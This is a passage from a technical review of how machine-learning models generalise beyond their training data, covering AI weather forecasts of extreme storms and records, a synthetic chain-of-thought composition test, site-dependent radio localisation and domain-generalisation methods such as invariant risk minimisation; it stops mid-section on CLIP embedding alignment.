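Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. FourCastNet, an early example, predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, and repeating this step gives a forecast for several days. Earlier tests gave some reason to hope that such a model could extrapolate. AI weather models had responded sensibly to small local disturbances unlike anything in their training data, and their short-term forecasts had stayed fairly accurate in a changed climate. A network that had learned how wind, pressure and moisture interact in weak cyclones might therefore be able to forecast strong ones.

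In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data. They deleted every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms, fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the samples and roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five hurricane categories.

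As a control, they made another training set by randomly deleting a quarter of the samples while keeping all the strong cyclones and matching the seasons. Two further sets lacked strong cyclones from just one ocean basin, the Western Pacific in one set and the North Atlantic in the other. They trained five networks with different random starting weights on each of the four reduced sets and on the full data, 25 networks in all.

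The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The researchers ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm. This gave 5,100 forecasts ($20 \times 51 \times 5$) each for the full data, the control and the set with no strong cyclones.

Forecasts of Hurricane Lee, which strengthened very quickly in 2023, show the difference. Networks trained on the full data or on the control set forecast the strengthening about a day late, and almost all of the 255 forecasts per set fell below 970 hPa. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would first weaken and then strengthen very slowly. Their forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, while the pressure in ERA5 fell to 960 hPa, according to a later summary by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

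The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When the forecasts began a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day. After that, the forecast storms strengthened much more slowly, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecasts began a day after a storm had passed 988 hPa, the networks forecast that it would weaken toward the strengths in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

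These errors are dangerous because they falsely reassure forecasters. The networks forecast a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 storm was coming. Forecasters often run a model many times and treat differences between the runs as a sign of uncertainty, but for Hurricane Lee every run predicted a storm much weaker than the real one.

The defect did not show up in standard scores either. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, on tropical weather as a whole and on Category 1 and 2 cyclones. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as networks trained on the full data.

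The control set rules out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The networks trained on the full data are the baseline for measuring the avoidable error. They also somewhat underestimated the storms' strength, but the additional error of the networks trained without strong cyclones was avoidable.

These networks' training data still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, so a range check on pressure alone would have classed the test storms as familiar. But storms outside the tropics draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs mainly from condensing water vapour. Lower pressure is also closely linked to stronger wind in the tropics, but much less so elsewhere.

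Another possible explanation is that the networks had not learned the relevant physics. In a real cyclone, the inward push of the pressure difference roughly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Sun and colleagues found that the networks' forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, but forecasts from networks trained on the full data violated it to a similar degree. Forcing a network's forecasts to satisfy the balance might therefore not help it forecast storms stronger than those in its training data.

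Removing strong cyclones from only one basin harmed the forecasts much less. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still forecast that Category 5 storms there would strengthen, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 test storms in that basin, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also forecast strengthening there. These results are evidence of translocation. They are somewhat surprising because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

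Both sets of networks still did worse than those trained on the full data. Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks had too few strong storms to learn from. This is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about 51% of the samples removed in the global version, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounted for only about 9%. Some of what the networks learned may therefore have been specific to each basin.

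The experiment is unusually clean because the only relevant difference between the training sets was the presence of strong cyclones. But it covers only one model and one kind of weather. The researchers expect the result to apply to other AI weather models because these learn in much the same way, though they call this speculation.

### Rainfall above the local record

The Dubai storm tests translocation in newer models. Average rainfall over a box 100 km wide around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, but the highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm, while FuXi, another AI model, forecast about 25 mm.

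The training data included rain this heavy, from storms of the same type that had brought up to 126 mm to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Sun and colleagues tested whether GraphCast relied on those storms by fine-tuning it on data altered so that no similar storm outside the Dubai area had more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the 2024 storm then dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still forecast the winds and pressure pattern correctly and its global scores hardly changed.

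This is good evidence that the original forecast drew on storms elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered data falsely limited rainfall in powerful storms to 30 mm, and even a network that could extrapolate from weak storms might have learned that limit. Deleting the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, avoids this problem.

Models can also forecast too little rain when the true amount is within the range of their training data, so a low forecast doesn't prove failed extrapolation either. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest rainfalls from similar storms in 2020 to 2023, all within that range. About 90 to 100 mm fell in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. One reason is that networks learn broad patterns more readily than fine detail, so their rainfall maps are too smooth. Smoothing also explains much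 of FuXi's error in Dubai. Its forecasts are sharper one day ahead, and at that range it predicted 44 mm, well above the local training maximum.

StormGen, a model that generates storms, may be a counterexample. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained it on a decade of rainfall in southeast Texas, withholding the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the start of a withheld storm, StormGen generated 32 possible continuations. For a typical storm, 34% of these came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and peak.

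StormGen produced storms beyond the boundary set for its training, but the researchers had instructed it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model would have to infer from its inputs that one was coming. The boundary was also drawn around combinations of duration and peak, so some withheld storms may have had a familiar duration or a familiar peak. The result suggests that a network can generate storms somewhat beyond its training data when instructed to, which is useful for testing flood defences. It does not conflict with FourCastNet's failure to forecast such a storm.

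### Newer models and broken records

Several newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts meant to cover the range of possible outcomes, instead of a single average. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). For the 2025 storms, it scored how much probability each ensemble gave to the cyclone's actual positions. Google DeepMind's FGN scored better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms, and its GenCast for 78%.

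Both AI models still underestimated peak winds in forecasts for the first several days, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. Part of this error may come from the training data, ERA5, which underestimates the winds in cyclones. Both models' forecasts stayed close to ERA5's wind strengths even after fine-tuning on data with stronger winds.

These results don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because the newer models' training data included strong cyclones. Good track predictions are also unsurprising, since a cyclone's path depends largely on winds over a wide area, which are not rare. FourCastNet predicted the paths well even when its training data contained no strong cyclones.

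*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 73 published comparisons. AI models mostly did better on cyclone tracks and temperature extremes, while physics-based models tended to do better on event intensity. The evidence on record-breaking events was narrower but favoured physics-based models.

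In the main global study of record-breaking weather, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took local records of heat, cold and wind from 1979 to 2017 and tested how well three AI models forecast later events that broke them. The AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast did better. Zhang says in AlphaGalileo's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

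Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that this pattern would appear even without a ceiling. The three models give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and an average is too low whenever the outcome is extremely high. Suppose that on certain days the temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and a perfect forecaster of the average always says 38. On the days that exceed a record of 40 degrees, the temperature averages 41.1, so the forecasts are 3.1 degrees too low. On the days that exceed 42 degrees, they are 4.7 degrees too low, so the error grows with the threshold even though the forecaster always gives the correct average.

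An ensemble allows a better test, because it can give a record some probability even when its average is ordinary. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one over land in 2022. If $u$ is the old record for heat, $x$ the observed temperature and $F(z)$ the forecast probability of a temperature of at most $z$, their main score is

$$\int_u^{\infty} \left[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\right]^2 dz$$

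where $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if the observed temperature is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. The score covers days with and without a record, so it penalises false alarms as well as missed records. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one for heat records and 34% to 41% better for cold. For wind, three were 16% to 19% better and the fourth was 29% worse.

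Much of the advantage for heat came from avoiding false alarms. For one model, WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement came from days when no record fell. When heat records were broken by a wide margin, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based one, though there were only 28 such cases and many may have come from the same heatwaves. For extreme cold, with 203 cases, all four did better than the physics-based ensemble when records fell.

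The choice of reference data also matters. When the researchers measured errors against ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather instead of ERA5, three of the AI ensembles generally lost their advantage at the old heat records. The exception was WeatherNext 2, whose developers had fine-tuned it on those estimates. When the researchers repeated the comparison using single forecasts instead of ensembles, the temperature ranking also depended on the reference. But for wind records that did occur, the physics-based forecast had smaller errors with either reference.

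Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted how often a heat record exceeded every forecast in an ensemble. This happened for 39% to 45% of records with the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, and for 9% to 21% with two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, so its misses came largely from biases that are simple to remove. The AI ensembles still had better overall scores for records than the corrected physics-based ensemble.

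Together, these comparisons suggest that forecasts are not generally capped at the local record, at least for temperature. They are weaker evidence that models can extrapolate to conditions found nowhere in their training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that a global training set may contain similar conditions from other places, so translocation, in which a model applies what it learned in one region to another, could explain the success. Only the cyclone experiment removed the strong events everywhere in the tropics, and nobody in these studies repeated it with the newer ensembles.

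### New combinations of familiar steps

The Dubai storm combined familiar values of wind and humidity in an unfamiliar way. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a similar kind of novelty. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. To control what the training data contained, they built an artificial setting called DataAlchemy and trained small language models in it from scratch.

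The tasks apply two operations in turn to a string of letters. One, here called "shift", moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, "rotate", moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model has to write the string after the first operation and then the final answer. On combinations of operations that were in the training data, the models got the whole chain exactly right 100% of the time. The results on new combinations were very different:

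| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| shift–shift, shift–rotate, rotate–shift | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–rotate, rotate–shift, rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| shift–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the models carried out the first operation correctly and then followed the closest combination from training. Asked to shift APPLE twice, a model writes NCCYR and then rotates it to CCYRN instead of shifting it back to APPLE. The rare correct answers are probably coincidences, because shifting and rotating give the same result for some strings, such as ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table.

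In the last two rows, the models performed the operations in the order they had learned. Their final answers were still right because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one of them with an operation for which order does matter, the models got no answers right in this test. A model can therefore answer correctly without following the instructions.

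Fine-tuning the models on a very small number of examples of the missing combination repaired the failure. A share of about 0.00015 was generally enough for accuracy to rise quickly. If this is a share of all four-letter strings, it is about 69 examples. That is too few to cover the other strings, so the models must have learned a rule that applies to them. In the first two rows of the table, the models were already familiar with both operations, and the new examples perhaps only had to teach them to use the same operation twice.

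Zhao and colleagues explain their results by the distance between the training and test distributions. They give a bound on the test error,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss, $n$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ the accepted chance that the bound fails. $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. It is 1 when the test contains only combinations that are absent from training. The bound then exceeds $2B$, although the loss can never exceed $B$, so it permits failure without predicting it. It does not explain the repair either. If the new examples make up a share of 0.00015 of the training data, $\Delta$ falls only from 1 to 0.99985, while accuracy rises steeply.

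The test's design may also explain the result. In the first row of the table, every training example that began with a rotation continued with a shift. The models may therefore have learned "after a rotation, shift" as a shortcut, since it fitted the training data perfectly. With only two operations, the data did little to train them to treat the second instruction as independent of the first. A test with dozens of operations, in which most pairs occur in training and a few are held back, would better show whether models can combine operations they have learned.

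The setting is also far simpler than ordinary language, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The models they trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. They found similar trends when they fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion weights on the same tasks, but these results are weak evidence of how current general-purpose models handle unfamiliar tasks in ordinary language. They also cite other studies in which language models generalised reliably, provided the training and test tasks shared an underlying structure.

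Fine-tuning did not always restore accuracy, even within DataAlchemy. In another test, the operations stayed the same but the strings contained familiar letters in new arrangements. Accuracy recovered quickly when the strings added for fine-tuning were close to the test strings, but stayed at its lowest level when they differed by three edits.

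## When the correct answer depends on the environment

Under concept shift, the same input has different correct answers in the training and target environments, so there may be no rule that works in both. When a network fails because it follows a shortcut or meets conditions missing from its training data, such a rule might exist, but the network has not learned it.

Suppose an input $x$ occurs in two environments, and its correct answer is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A fixed rule that uses only $x$ gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one. If the rule instead answers at random, giving 1 with probability $p$, its error rate on this input is $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. These rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

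A similar limit applies when the answer is a number or a position. If the correct answers are $a$ and $b$, any fixed answer $z$ satisfies

$$|z-a| + |z-b| \ge |a-b|$$

so in one of the environments it is off by at least half the distance between $a$ and $b$. A network trained to minimise squared error on equal amounts of data from both will settle on the midpoint, which is wrong in both.

A larger network or more data would not change this, because the argument assumes only that the rule's sole input is $x$. A rule that also receives information $e$ about the environment can answer 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that concept shift is especially common in tabular data, partly because the tables leave out variables that affect the answer. Information about the environment,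 such as labelled samples from the target, a map, or the equipment's settings, can stand in for those variables.

### How a site shapes a radio measurement

In radio, an environment is a physical place. A mobile network can estimate a phone's position from the signal that arrives at a base station, the fixed installation that phones connect to. The simplest measurement is the signal's strength. *Efficient Deep Learning Adaptation for Cross-Environment RSS-Based Indoor Localization* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses the standard model, in which strength is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, where $d$ is distance and $\alpha$ depends on the surroundings. If $\alpha$ is 2 in one building and 3 in another, a phone 64 m away in the first produces the same strength as a phone 16 m away in the second, because $64^2 = 16^3$. A rule that estimates distance from strength alone will therefore be off by at least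 24 m in at least one of the buildings.

Modern base stations measure much more than strength. A phone's signal spreads in many directions. Part of it may travel straight to the base station, while other parts bounce off walls or bend around corners and arrive later, from other angles. The base station has several antennas and divides the signal into many frequencies. On each antenna and frequency it records the sum of everything that arrives. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RA-LWLM*, write this measurement, called the channel, as

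$$h_m = \sum_{l=1}^{L} g_l\, a(\theta_l)\, e^{-j 2\pi m \Delta \tau_l} + n_m$$

Here $h_m$ contains the values at all the antennas on frequency number $m$, $L$ is the number of paths, $\Delta$ is the spacing between frequencies, $j$ is the imaginary unit and $n_m$ is noise. Path $l$ has a strength and phase $g_l$, a delay $\tau_l$ and an angle of arrival $\theta_l$, and $a(\theta_l)$ is the pattern a wave from that angle makes across the antennas. Differences between antennas therefore carry information about the angles, and differences between frequencies about the delays.

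The site determines most of these quantities. The geometry of the surroundings determines which paths exist, and the materials determine how much energy a wave keeps when it reflects off or passes through them (He, Yang and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence Empowered Channel Prediction*, 2026).

Suppose a base station detects a single path from due east with a delay of 200 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 60 m of travel. On an open site, the phone is 60 m to the east. On another site, a building blocks the direct path, and the signal reaches the base station by reflecting at a right angle off a wall 30 m to the east. That phone is 30 m east and 30 m north. The two measurements are identical if the second phone transmits strongly enough to make up for the energy lost at the wall. The positions are 42 m apart, so any rule that assigns one position to each measurement is off by at least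 21 m at one of the sites. Real measurements usually combine many paths, which makes exact matches between sites less likely.

In *Towards a Unified Few-Shot Learning Evaluation Framework for RF Fingerprinting*, Shi, Mahzoon and colleagues describe the general form of the problem for a related task, recognising a device from small imperfections in its transmitter. The received signal is $X = g(Y, Z)$, where $Y$ is the device and $Z$ the surroundings, and the network has to work out $Y$ from $X$ without seeing $Z$. This is ordinary classification if $Z$ stays the same, but if $Z$ changes, a fixed rule can always be right only if no two devices ever produce the same signal in different surroundings.

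### What all sites share and what one site adds

Radio waves obey the same physical laws at every site, and only the surroundings differ. Several recent systems therefore learn from many sites how radio waves behave in general, and use data about the new site to account for its surroundings.

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Analogical Learning for Cross-Scenario Generalization*, built a network that locates a phone by comparing a new measurement with up to 64 references, which are measurements from the same site with known positions. One part of the network compares the measurements and turns their similarities into weights. Another part uses these weights to combine the reference positions. The network repeats this over eight layers, comparing the measurements differently in each.

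The part of the network that outputs the position receives the weights and the reference positions but not the measurement, so the network can't easily memorise which measurement belongs to which place. It learns from many sites how to compare measurements, and the references supply the information specific to each site.

The largest test simulated radio waves in nine areas, each 200 m by 200 m, in San Francisco, Shanghai and Singapore. After training on the six areas in the first two cities, the network located phones in Singapore with an average error of less than a metre. Three conventional networks, which turn a measurement directly into a position, had errors of up to nearly 100 m there. For comparison, always guessing the centre of an area would give an average error of about 77 m if phones were spread evenly over it.

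This comparison is uneven, however, because only the new network received a rough satellite position, which it used to choose the references nearest to the phone. By default, that position was only 0.77 m off on average. Two other results are better evidence. In one of the Singapore squares, the network started from satellite errors of several metres and reduced them to less than a metre in most places by repeating the search. In another simulation, a version that chose its references at random also worked, though less accurately.

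The method avoids retraining at a new site but still requires a survey of it. The network picked its references from about 20,000 measured positions per site, or one for every two square metres. Ye, Li and Juang (2026) point out in *Ten Years of Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* that such measurements use some of the radio capacity that the learned system is supposed to save. The evidence across sites also comes only from simulation, because the tests on real measurements covered a single indoor space. The references in those tests came from part of one route through the space, and the test points came from the rest of that route and a second one.

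Pan and colleagues' system works without a satellite position. A pretrained network summarises each measurement as a list of numbers, and the system finds the 15 most similar entries among 4,000 labelled measurements from the site. A second network then estimates the position from those 15. The researchers trained it on 20 simulated sites and tested it both at new positions on those sites and on 10 new sites, with these median errors:

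| Method | Examples from the site | Training sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of the strongest path, without training | None | 4.37 m | 4.40 m |
| One network trained on all 20 sites | None | 0.72 m | 2.27 m |
| Position of the most similar example | 4,000 | 0.82 m | 0.78 m |
| Full system | 4,000 | 0.49 m | 0.53 m |

The geometric method was about equally accurate everywhere, but it was poor because it treats the strongest path as a straight line to the phone. Most of the improvement at new sites came from having local examples. Copying the position of the most similar example gave an error of 0.78 m, and the second network reduced this to 0.53 m, almost the same as networks trained separately for each site.

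The number of local examples mattered more than the number of training sites. With 16 training sites, the mean error at new sites fell from 2.45 m to 0.80 m as the number of local examples rose from 200 to 6,400. With 4,000 local examples, it fell only from 1.22 m to 0.76 m as the number of training sites rose from 1 to 64. *Context is Environment* (2023) proves, under assumptions about how the data arise, that a model given enough examples from a new environment can make the best possible predictions there if that environment is close enough to a training environment.

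When local data are plentiful, the common part may add little. Zhang and Zhang reused most of a network from one site and refitted its first layer at three others, using 1,000 to 22,616 labelled samples at each. The main benefit was faster training, with training time falling by at most 15%.

The common part matters more when a site cannot supply enough data on its own. *Learning the Channel Gain from Anywhere to Anywhere via Cross-environment Transformer Estimators* (Dhara and Romero, 2026) predicts how much of a signal survives between any two points in an area, measured as the channel gain. Two points have six coordinates between them, so a grid with only 10 values per coordinate has a million entries, but a site with 40 fixed terminals provides at most $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ measurements.

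Dhara and Romero write the estimate as $g_{\psi,\theta}(r', r'')$, where $r'$ and $r''$ are the two points. The parameters $\psi$ describe what is common to all sites, such as how waves spread and interact with matter, while $\theta$ describes what is specific to one site, such as the position, shape and material of its buildings. During training, they repeatedly split each site's measurements in two and adjusted $\psi$ so that the network could predict one part from the other. This is a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. They keep $\psi$ fixed at a new site.

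Some versions first condensed a site's measurements into a single description $\theta$, but these hardly improved with more measurements. The final version, CRETE, instead feeds the set of measurements $\mathcal{M}$ straight into the network, so the estimate becomes $g_\psi(r', r''; \mathcal{M})$. Dhara and Romero also built in some common knowledge by hand. For example, the gain is the same in both directions, and rotating the whole map does not change it, so CRETE first converts every problem to a standard orientation.

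CRETE was tested on simulated measurements from 85 urban layouts, 17 of which were kept out of training. It reached an average error of 10 decibels (dB) with a fifth of the measurements the best competing method needed. The resulting map is still rough, because an error of 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. The tests used no real measurements.

A map can also supply the local information. He and colleagues trained a network on satellite images and radio measurements from 18 places. In two other places, its predictions of signal loss closely matched the measurements. Building outlines were the most useful detail. Sharper images helped only up to a point, after which details such as roof tiles acted as noise. *Digital Twin-Guided Wireless Localization via Probabilistic Inverse Learning* (2026) uses a digital twin, a computer model of the site, to relate each position to the measurement it should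 produce, then works back from an actual measurement to the position.

### Generating the local part of a network

In *Fast Cross-Scenario Adaptation of CSI Models via Channel Conditional Parameter Generation*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the local information into the network's weights. In one of their tasks, a phone compresses its channel measurement into a short code, and a network at the base station reconstructs the measurement. Compression loses detail, so different channels can produce similar codes, and the best reconstruction depends on which channels are common at the site.

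They write the weights of certain layers as $W = W_0 + BA$. $W_0$ comes from general training and is the same at every site, while $BA$ is a small correction for one site. They fitted a correction for each of many simulated sites, then trained a second network, the generator, to predict a site's correction from the codes received there. At a new site, the generator produces a correction in about 3 seconds, while training one takes about an hour.

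On new sites, the average reconstruction error was −21.24 dB without a correction, −26.96 dB with a generated one and −27.22 dB with one trained at the site. These errors equal about 0.75%, 0.20% and 0.19% of the signal's energy. If the correction trained at the site is the target-trained reference, the generated one recovered about 98% of the avoidable gap.

The generator needs no labelled samples from the new site, even though unlabelled inputs alone cannot reveal concept shift. It can work because sites that need different corrections tend to produce different codes, and the generator has learned from earlier sites which corrections go with which codes. It would fail if two sites produced the same codes but needed different corrections.

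It is unclear how much of the improvement came from information about the site, because the uncorrected network had trained on only 10% of the simulated sites, while the generator had learned from most of the others. A single network trained on all those sites, without information identifying each one, would have been a fairer baseline.

### The pooled-model test

Such a baseline also helps distinguish concept shift from the other two causes. An engineer trains one pooled model on plentiful data from both environments, without telling it which environment each example came from, then compares it in each environment with a model trained only there. If the pooled model does about as well as the separate ones, a single rule can serve both environments, so the original failure probably came from a shortcut or from missing conditions. If only the separate models do well, the pooled model probably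 lacks information about the environment.

Pooling data from different environments can reduce accuracy by a little or a lot. In the earlier example with features A and B, a model trained on equal amounts of data from both environments would follow A and score 90% in each. This would remove the whole avoidable gap, but accuracy in the source would fall by 5 points because B was the better guide there. If an input's correct answer is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, a pooled model would be right only half the time on average, while separate models would always be right.

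After training on two hospitals together, the X-ray network of Zech and colleagues ranked patients within each hospital about as well as networks trained on that hospital alone. FourCastNet could also forecast strong cyclones when its training data included them. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, conventional radio networks trained jointly on four neighbouring simulated sites made far larger errors at those sites than networks trained on each site separately.

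*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) uses this distinction to explain why simply pooling the data works so well on standard image tasks. In those tasks, the same function of the image gives the best answer in every domain. In language tasks, the best answer to the same input more often differs between domains, for instance when annotators apply different standards of what is offensive.

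A pooled model can also fail because it is too small or because its training went badly. To check, the engineer can retrain it with the environment's identity as an extra input. If its accuracy recovers, the missing information caused the failure. The inputs to Pan and colleagues' shared network included the base station's height and orientation, which could identify the site because the researchers had drawn them at random for each one. Its median error at its 20 training sites was only 0.72 m. But those sites had two to four rectangular buildings each, which may also have made the task easier than in Chen and colleagues' cities.

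A model may pass the test because the input reveals which environment it came from, as the X-rays revealed the hospital. The model can then learn a separate rule for each environment, and neither rule is guaranteed to hold in a third. Pan and colleagues' shared network did reasonably well across its training sites, but its error roughly tripled at new ones. An engineer with data from a third environment can check for this by leaving that data out of the training pool and testing the model on it.

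## What wider training achieves before any target data are seen

An engineer with no data from the target environment can still train on several source environments. One strategy is to use the differences between them to find a rule that holds in all of them. The other is to train on so much varied data that the target is likely to resemble something in it.

### Searching for a rule that holds in every environment

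The best-known method for finding such a rule is invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in a 2019 paper of that name. It assumes that a genuine cue relates to the correct answer in the same way everywhere, while a shortcut's relation to the answer changes from place to place.

In the earlier example, feature A agrees with the answer 90% of the time everywhere, while feature B agrees 95% of the time at the training hospital but 20% at the target. If we add a second training hospital where B agrees 89% of the time, the best weight for A is 2.20 at both training hospitals, but the best weight for B is 2.94 at the first and $\ln(0.89/0.11) = 2.09$ at the second.

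If the engineer pools equal amounts of data from the two hospitals, B matches the answer 92% of the time and gets a weight of $\ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44$. This is still more than 2.20, so the pooled model follows B and scores 20% in the target. But the best weight for B differs between the two hospitals, and invariant risk minimisation uses that difference.

The method splits the model into a part $\Phi$ that extracts features and a part $w$ that turns them into an answer. It then looks for

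$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that } w \text{ minimises } R_e(w' \circ \Phi) \text{ over all } w' \text{, for every } e$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in training environment $e$. In other words, the same $w$ must be the best possible use of the features in each environment separately. If $\Phi$ passes on B, no single $w$ qualifies, because the two hospitals need different weights. If it passes on only A, a weight of 2.20 is best at both. The resulting model scores 90% at every hospital, which is 2 points worse than the pooled model on the training hospitals and 70 points better in the target.

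Checking this condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem in each environment for every candidate $\Phi$. The 2019 paper therefore replaces it with a penalty and minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dc} R_e(c \cdot f) \Big|_{c=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $c$ multiplies the output of the whole model $f$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if making the model a little more or less confident would not reduce its loss in that environment. For the pooled rule in the example, the derivative is not zero in either hospital, because the rule is not confident enough for the first and too confident for the second.

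The paper's demonstration used handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label better than their shape did during training. Colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. Shape agreed 75% of the time in all three. A model trained in the standard way on the pooled data from both training environments scored 17% in the test, while one trained with invariant risk minimisation scored 67%.

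The method can reject an unstable feature only if the feature's relation to the answer differs between the training environments. If B agreed with the answer 95% of the time at both training hospitals, it would pass the test and the model would use it. With many unstable features, some combination of them may happen to look stable across a few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that, for a class of linear models, the method may choose such a combination unless there are more training environments than unstable features. A photograph can contain thousands of unstable features, which is more than the number of environments in most datasets.

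A large network can also satisfy the penalty whichever features it uses. If it fits every training example with near certainty, its loss and the derivative of that loss are both close to zero. The assumption about genuine cues can fail too. If A's reliability also varied between hospitals, a strict version of the method would discard both features.

### The comparison with plain pooled training

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods of domain generalisation but had tested them with different networks, datasets and amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, with seven image datasets, and gave each method the same network and tuning effort. None of the special methods, including invariant risk minimisation, beat plain training on the pooled sources by more than one point on average. Much of the earlier progress had apparently come from better networks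 and more careful tuning.

More recent comparisons give similar results for invariance. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tested newer methods on five DomainBed datasets, leaving out one domain at a time. Plain pooled training averaged 65.5%. CORAL, which trains the network's features to vary together in the same way in every source domain, averaged 65.0%. For models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound, *REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2026 benchmark by Dong and colleagues in which specialised methods improved only marginally on pooled training.

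However, other methods now do much better than pooled training. In the tests by Teterwak and colleagues, averaging the network's weights over training raised the score to 73.6%. CLIPood, which also keeps the fine-tuned network close to its pretrained version, reached 78.1%.

The network had already been trained on about 400 million captioned images, so these figures should also be compared with its score before any further training, 71.5%. Plain fine-tuning on the source domains lowered that score by 6 points, and avoiding this loss accounts for about half of CLIPood's advantage over pooled training. The comparison is less even than DomainBed's, because Teterwak and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers recommended instead of tuning all the methods alike.

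The same change of approach has taken place in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) review more than 40 methods for training networks on computer-generated scenes so that they work on real ones. Older methods randomise colours and textures so that the network cannot rely on them, or remove style information from its features. Newer methods start from a very broadly pretrained model and aim to preserve what it has learned. Schwonberg and Gottschalk also point out that many older methods borrow textures from real photographs. That may be sensible in practice, but real images are supposed to be the unseen target.

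### What pretraining has already covered

If pretraining does most of the work, the results should depend on what it covered. Teterwak and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a type of model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Training moves the embedding of each image towards that of its caption. For every test image $I$, they measured how close it already was to its correct label $T$, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog", before any fine-tuning:

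$$\text{alignment} = \frac{f_I(I) \cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I) \rVert \, \lVert f_T(T) \rVert}$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ give the two embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between them.

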